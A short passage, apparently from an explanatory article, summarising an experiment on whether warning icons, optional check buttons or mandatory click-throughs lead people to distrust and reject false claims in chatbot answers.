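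The researchers also tested ways to prompt checking. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had a button they could click to check it, and some had to click the button to continue. The icon alone did not reduce trust, much like ChatGPT's disclaimer in the economics experiments. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Some of that difference may exist because people who already doubted the answer had more reason to click. The group that had to click is a fairer test because people were assigned to it at random. Nearly half of the people with a choice used the button, so a correction shown only after an optional click would leave more than half of them with the original answer.
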